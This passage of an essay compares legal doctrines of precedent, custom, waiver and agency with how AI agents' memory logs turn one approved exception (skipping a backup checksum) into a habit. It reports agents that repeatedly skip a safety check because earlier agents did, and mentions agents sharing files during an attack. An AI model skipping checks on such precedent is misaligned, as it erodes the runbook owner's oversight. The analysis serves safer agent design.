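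Both accounts therefore give some reason to blame the model's tendencies more than its records. They are weak evidence of how common either problem is, because each comes from one frustrated developer using one company's agents, with no comparison run.

### Permissions and warnings

The two accounts suggest that agents follow permissions more readily than warnings. This is plausible, because a permission usually lets the agent skip a step, while a warning usually adds one. The O'Reilly developer's remedies are consistent with this. He banned phrases such as "want me to" but replaced the ban within a day because he expected the agent to find other wording. He then wrote a rule that made "done" an acceptable way to end a response, and the old pattern had not returned in that workspace when he published. But the new rule also contained prohibitions, the test was short, and he admits that his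 vigilance may explain part of the result.

Experiments don't clearly support the idea. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, overbroad permission notes had large effects, but so did notes about a user's complaints, which work more like warnings. Zarzycki cites a preprint in which prohibitions helped coding agents, but random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones, so the rules' content may not explain the benefit. Zhu and colleagues addressed a different question by comparing rules with examples.

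A fair test would also need to measure what the agent does without any note. Suppose an agent with no note skips the checksum in 60% of restores. A note permitting the skip raises this to 90%, and a note warning against it lowers it to 30%. The agent appears to follow the permission 90% of the time and the warning only 70% of the time, yet each note changed its behavior by 30 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

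### The chain nobody has documented

No public source appears to document every step from one tolerated exception to a default across a fleet of agents. A full record would need the original permission, the note or skill that came from it, logs of later agents reading it, and evidence that the practice became more common among those agents but not among others doing the same work.

There is evidence that the same text can reach many agents. In Zarzycki's census, 3.4% of projects' instructions shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners, though shared text may come from a common source and is not necessarily a bad rule. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shared messages and files with one another. This does not show precedent forming over time.

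The chain may be missing from published reports because it is rare, or because the companies that could trace it have no reason to publish it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also note gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail.

Researchers could look for part of the chain without any company's help. Zarzycki points out that a project's commits can show whether it follows its own instructions. A researcher could find the commit that added an exception to an instruction file, such as permission to merge without tests, and count how often agents merged without tests before and after it. If the exception had an end date, later commits would show whether the agents stopped.

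## Legal precedent, custom and course of dealing as models for the authority of memory

Commits can show that agents followed an exception, but not whether they should have. Lawyers have long dealt with similar questions. Courts follow earlier judgments, governments cite what other governments do, and businesses rely on what a customer has accepted before. Past conduct binds people only under certain conditions, which differ across these fields.

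### Decisions that bind later courts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it are a good reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if it helps determine what the law is, so that later courts have to follow it. Individuals usually treat their own past decisions as useful guides and reconsider them if they have doubts, whereas institutions often follow decisions they no longer agree with.

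The 31 logged restores without a checksum have a little theoretical authority as evidence that skipping the check seldom causes immediate trouble, but nothing in the log gives them practical authority.

Common-law countries such as England and the United States give court decisions practical authority under the doctrine of stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided. Lower courts must follow higher ones (vertical stare decisis), and a court must also follow its own earlier decisions, though less strictly (horizontal stare decisis). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites *Dobbs*, the 2022 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned its own precedents on abortion. The majority called following precedent a norm but "not an inexorable command", while the dissenters accused the majority of abandoning a principle central to the rule of law.

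If an operator ranks above an agent as a higher court ranks above a lower one, the agent should follow the operator's decision when the same facts come up again. Stare decisis would therefore support skipping the checksum the next time the database fails while the checksum service is down, unless the operator had limited the permission to one night. The runbook's owner, who ranks above the operator, could decide otherwise.

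Only the ruling on the disputed question of law binds later courts. Lawyers call this part of a judgment the ratio decidendi and other remarks obiter dicta. Judges seldom state the ratio explicitly, so later readers have to work out how general it is. In one famous case, a manufacturer was liable after a woman fell ill from drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if the maker is careless.

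The operator's decision could also support a narrow or a broad rule, but it does not support the rule in the checksum note, because the operator never considered a slow service.

Most court cases set no precedent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the parties disagree only about what happened. A court sets a precedent only when it resolves a dispute about the law. In most of the 31 restores, probably nobody asked whether the agent could skip the checksum, so there was no decision to follow.

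### Narrowing a precedent or overturning it

A court can sometimes avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, which means pointing to a relevant difference in the new facts. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to return it. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it:

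first ruling: trust property + breach of trust + no payment → return it

later ruling: trust property + breach of trust + no payment + reliance on the gift → keep it

Any court may distinguish a precedent, but its ruling must keep every factor in the earlier ruling, add at least one more, and still give the same result on the earlier facts. Distinguishing can therefore only narrow a precedent. Some courts may also overrule a precedent, which removes its binding force because it was wrongly decided.

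A similar division of powers might suit agents. An agent asked to skip the checksum during a second outage could distinguish the first outage, and run the checksum, if the backup disk had started to report errors. Letting every agent narrow an exception this way carries little risk, because the ordinary rule then applies again. It would be much riskier to let every agent distinguish the runbook itself, since exceptions begin with claims such as "the runbook did not foresee an outage."

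When a new case falls outside the ratio, a court can still use the old case as an analogy, which may persuade the court but does not bind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* add that an earlier case has no weight as an analogy if the court finds no convincing rationale for it. By that standard, a log entry that gives no reason would carry no weight in situations other than the one it records.

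American federal appeals courts routinely label some opinions non-precedential when they issue them. A federal rule lets lawyers cite any of these opinions issued since 2007, but later panels need not follow them. A label on a stored exception would likewise have to indicate separately whether agents may cite the exception and whether they must follow it.

Officially, French courts apply the law but don't make it. Their judgments don't cite earlier cases, although lawyers regularly cite them. In some civil-law systems, a long series of similar decisions can gain something like the force of precedent, which is known as jurisprudence constante. Caputo mentions a 1929 article arguing that jurisprudence constante might be a better system than stare decisis.

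A rule that gives authority only to a long, consistent series of decisions would protect a runbook against a lone exception. But a long series is convincing only if each court considered the question for itself. If 30 agents copied the first one to skip the checksum, the series contains only one judgment, as in an information cascade. The company's log would also fail the consistency requirement, because agents verified the checksum in nine of the 40 restores.

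### Practice that states accept as law

International law has no legislature, so some of its rules come from what states do. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, lists among its sources "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explain that a rule of custom requires both a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law (opinio juris), and that each needs its own evidence. Rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state is a common practice, for example, but it isn't a rule of custom because nobody thinks the law requires it.

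The International Court of Justice distinguished common practice from binding custom in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along lines equally distant from the neighboring coasts. Because West Germany's coast curves inward, these lines would have left it only a triangle of seabed. The court held, by eleven votes to six, that the three countries were not obliged to use this method. States may draw boundaries this way because it is convenient, so their conduct shows custom only if it is "evidence of a belief that this practice is rendered obligatory" by law.

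A claim that agents may skip the checksum concerns permission rather than obligation, but a similar test applies. The International Law Commission also requires evidence of acceptance when states claim a legal right, and it doesn't count conduct that states adopt only for convenience or political expediency. By that test, 31 skipped checks wouldn't count if agents skipped them because the service was slow.

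The Commission also cites the court's view that conduct contrary to an established rule should generally count as a breach, not as a sign of a new rule. A state that defends such conduct by claiming an exception confirms the rule. Similarly, the operator who said, in effect, "skip it tonight because the service is down" assumed that agents must verify the checksum on other nights. The original permission is therefore evidence for the rule that the note later weakened. The Commission gives less weight to statements that officials make in the heat of the moment, and an operator during an outage is in a similar position.

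A state's silence can show that it accepts a practice, but only if it knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and had reason to do so. By the same test, a runbook owner who never reads the log has not accepted the exceptions recorded in it by staying silent.

A state can also avoid being bound by a new custom if it is a persistent objector, meaning that it objects openly while the custom is forming and keeps objecting. Some members of the International Law Commission thought this doctrine concerned how custom forms more than how to identify it. Formation and identification are hard to separate in an agent's memory, because a later agent can only identify an objection that the system has kept. If a database team opposed restores without a checksum from the start, its objection would need to stay with every record of such restores.

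### Conduct under a contract

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on commercial transactions that American states have enacted with some variations. Section 1-303 covers three kinds of past conduct that can help a court interpret an agreement. Suppose a contract requires a mill to deliver flour to a bakery every Monday, but the flour always comes on Tuesday.

If the Tuesday deliveries happen under the current contract and the bakery accepts them, the parties have a course of performance. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) requires that the agreement involve repeated occasions for performance, and that the other party know what is happening, have a chance to object, and accept it or let it pass. If the Tuesday deliveries happened under earlier contracts between the same mill and bakery, they may form a course of dealing,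 which the Washington State Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* limits to conduct that fairly establishes a common basis of understanding. If mills in the area regularly deliver a day late, this may be a usage of trade. The Maine Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade* (2009) requires a party that wants to rely on a usage of trade in court to give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise.

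Restores under the current runbook are like a course of performance, restores under an earlier runbook are like a course of dealing, and the habits of agents at other companies are like a usage of trade. A memory system that mixed the three would lose a distinction that can decide a contract case.

Under the New York provision in Public.Law's *Course of Performance or Practical Construction* (2014), a court reads the terms and the conduct as consistent if it reasonably can. If it can't, express terms prevail over a course of performance, which prevails over a course of dealing or a usage of trade. The runbook, as the express terms, would therefore prevail over the 31 restores.

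But under the same provision, a course of performance can show that a party waived a term, meaning that it gave up the right to insist on that term. So although the mill can't argue that "Monday" means Tuesday, it can argue that the bakery gave up its right to complain about the late deliveries it accepted. Similarly, an owner who knowingly let 31 skipped checks pass would have a weak case for blaming the agents, even though the runbook never changed.

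A party can usually retract a waiver for future deliveries by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so heavily that retraction would be unjust. The runbook's owner could likewise announce that agents must verify checksums from now on. Agents lose nothing by this, though customers might object if the company had promised them faster restores. The owner also has to find and update every note and skill that contains the old permission, which is harder than notifying a single trading partner.

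Many contracts have a no-waiver clause, under which letting one breach pass does not excuse the next. A runbook could include a similar line. Courts sometimes find that the parties have waived the no-waiver clause itself by ignoring it for long enough, so the runbook line would likewise help most with the first few exceptions.

### Authority through acquiescence

In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of another, called the principal. A shop manager may have a $500 spending limit but regularly place $700 orders. If the owner knows this and pays every bill without comment, the manager can reasonably conclude that she has authority to place similar orders. Suppliers who have seen the owner pay may also be entitled to rely on the manager's authority.

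This doctrine supports the workaround more than the others do, because it requires no explicit decision. But it still depends on what the principal knew. The manager saw the owner pay the bills, whereas an AI agent reading the log sees only what earlier agents did. The manager's reasoning also would not extend from $700 orders to a new lease, or from a restore during an outage to one on an ordinary night.

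### Where the doctrines disagree

The table applies each doctrine to the restore that the operator approved and to the 31 in the log, assuming that nobody discussed the checksum in those 31.

| Doctrine | One approved restore | 31 restores without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Stare decisis | Binds agents under that operator on the same facts | No precedent, because nobody decided the question |
| Jurisprudence constante | Too few decisions | Too inconsistent, and not clearly decisions |
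| International custom | Not a general practice | Mere usage, unless those able to object accepted it as permitted |
| Course of performance | Not a sequence of conduct | May show a waiver if the owner knew and could object |
| Agency | Permission for that restore | May show authority if the principal knew and let it pass |

Under stare decisis, a single decision can bind, and repetition adds little. In contract and agency law, repetition can matter even if nobody ever gave a reason for the practice. But frequency alone is not enough under any doctrine in the table, so none of them supports an agent that skips the checksum only because most of its predecessors did.

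A company could reasonably use different standards for different tasks. Acquiescence is a fair test when the owner sees the result, as with the layout of a weekly report, because someone who dislikes the layout will probably complain. A skipped safety check leaves no visible result for the owner to object to, so someone with authority over the rule should have to approve that kind of exception explicitly.

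### What a record would need

A common-law judgment has five parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the outcome. The log entry "restore completed, checksum skipped" contains the outcome and one fact. The checksum note contains something like a ruling, but not the facts or reasoning that would show how widely it applies.

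The doctrines suggest five fields for a recorded exception. The last column shows how someone might have filled them in after the outage.

| Field | Why it matters in law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A decision's force depends on the rank and powers of whoever made it | Operator on duty, who may approve single restores |
| Ground | Without a reason, nobody can tell which later cases are similar | A long outage seemed worse than a small risk of corruption |
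| Cases covered | A ruling does not extend to questions that nobody decided | This restore only, with the checksum service down |
| Objections | Silence counts only if people knew and could respond | Runbook owner informed at 9 a.m., no reply yet |
| Use by later agents | People may cite some decisions that nobody has to follow | May cite as history, not as permission |

The note "No reply yet" prevents a later agent from mistaking an unread message for consent. The recorded reason also shows when the exception has lost its purpose. If the company installs a second checksum service that takes over when the first fails, the operator's reason no longer applies, even if the exception has not expired.

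No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents apply exceptions more narrowly when records have these fields. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, full transcripts usually reduced the harm but did not end it, so better records would probably help without solving the problem. Filling in the fields for every formatting preference would waste time, so a company could require them only for departures from written rules.

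### Why a log entry is not a judgment

A log entry normally records a decision that nobody argued against, with no reasons given and no way to appeal. A court hears from the people who stand to lose from its decision, but when the operator approved the restore, nobody spoke for the customers whose records might have been corrupt. A judge has no stake in the result, whereas the operator wanted the outage to end. Judges give reasons that later readers can question, and the losing side can often appeal. Caputo adds that Congress can overturn a court's decision by passing a law, which shows courts that they extrapolated wrongly.

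Common-law systems give precedent its force partly because of these procedures, so an agent's log deserves much less authority than a court's judgment, even when all five of the log's fields are filled in. Contract law works without a hearing, but it relies on the other party to protect its own interests. A runbook's owner may not notice a missing checksum the way a bakery notices a late flour delivery.

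### Alignment as jurisprudence

Caputo makes the most ambitious comparison between law and AI. He argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, has the same structure as jurisprudence, the theory of how judges should decide cases. His reason is that judges and models both extrapolate from past examples to new situations. In his comparison, training data are a model's precedents, and fine-tuning directs the model to the ones that matter most for the case at hand. He wrote most of the essay in 2024, and it concerns models in general, not agents' memories.

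He compares Constitutional AI, Anthropic's alignment method in which a model judges outputs against written principles, to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of moral principles. He compares a case-based alignment method from the University of Washington to Cass Sunstein's view that lawyers reason mainly by analogy between particular cases.

The Washington researchers collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which facts, such as a user's age, would change the right response. A language model then varied those facts to write versions of each case, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond. Nobody had yet used the method to train a model when Caputo wrote, and he has since started working with the team.

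The main difficulty Sunstein identifies in reasoning by analogy is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so the reasoner needs some theory of which similarities matter. Caputo also discusses an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a father takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave, but the boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. An agent that retrieves the record of an old restore has the same problem, because similarity search doesn't identify which resemblances matter.

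Caputo suggests combining written principles with decided cases, and letting the public discuss how the principles apply to them. A company could try this on a small scale by showing the runbook's owner three versions of the same restore, with the checksum service down, slow or working normally, and asking in which of them an agent may proceed. The answers would settle the scope of the exception before an agent had to guess. Caputo says his proposals still need experiments.

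His comparison between training data and precedent is looser than it first appears. Under vertical stare decisis, a single decision by a higher court outweighs any number from lower courts. Caputo himself calls models "majoritarian machines" because they tend to reproduce the most common view in their training data. In a training set, the 31 restores could easily outweigh one written objection from the runbook's owner, even though the owner's role is closer to that of the higher court.

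### For and against following the past

The usual argument for precedent begins with consistency, since treating identical cases differently seems unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this argument where the law allows more than one answer. For instance, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the original owner. Either choice is defensible, so a court has good reason to follow whichever one it made before. But fairness doesn't require a court to repeat a mistake. An agent can sensibly copy the date format of earlier reports for consistency, but if the operator was wrong to skip the checksum on one database, consistency is no reason to skip it on the next.

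Precedent also helps people plan by showing them what a court is likely to do. According to the encyclopedia, this is a good reason for courts to sometimes follow even mistaken decisions, though they have to weigh predictability against the harm a bad rule does. It gives less support to the related argument that courts should follow precedent because people already expect them to. That argument is circular, because the expectation is legitimate only if courts have some other reason to follow their past decisions. For example, a company that orders stationery in January has not promised its supplier another order in June, even if the supplier expects one.

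Finally, precedent saves effort, which is why developers gave agents memory. An agent that had to reconsider every build command would be slow and expensive, and most of what it remembers has nothing to do with permission.

The main objection is path dependence, meaning that the order in which cases arrive can determine the rule. The backup happened to be sound the first time the company had to decide whether to skip a checksum. Had it been corrupt, the operator might still have skipped the check for the same reasons, but the agent would have written a note never to skip it. Courts can overrule a precedent that came from an unlucky first case, but only after someone brings a new case, and nobody has a reason to challenge the agent's note as long as the restores appear to work.
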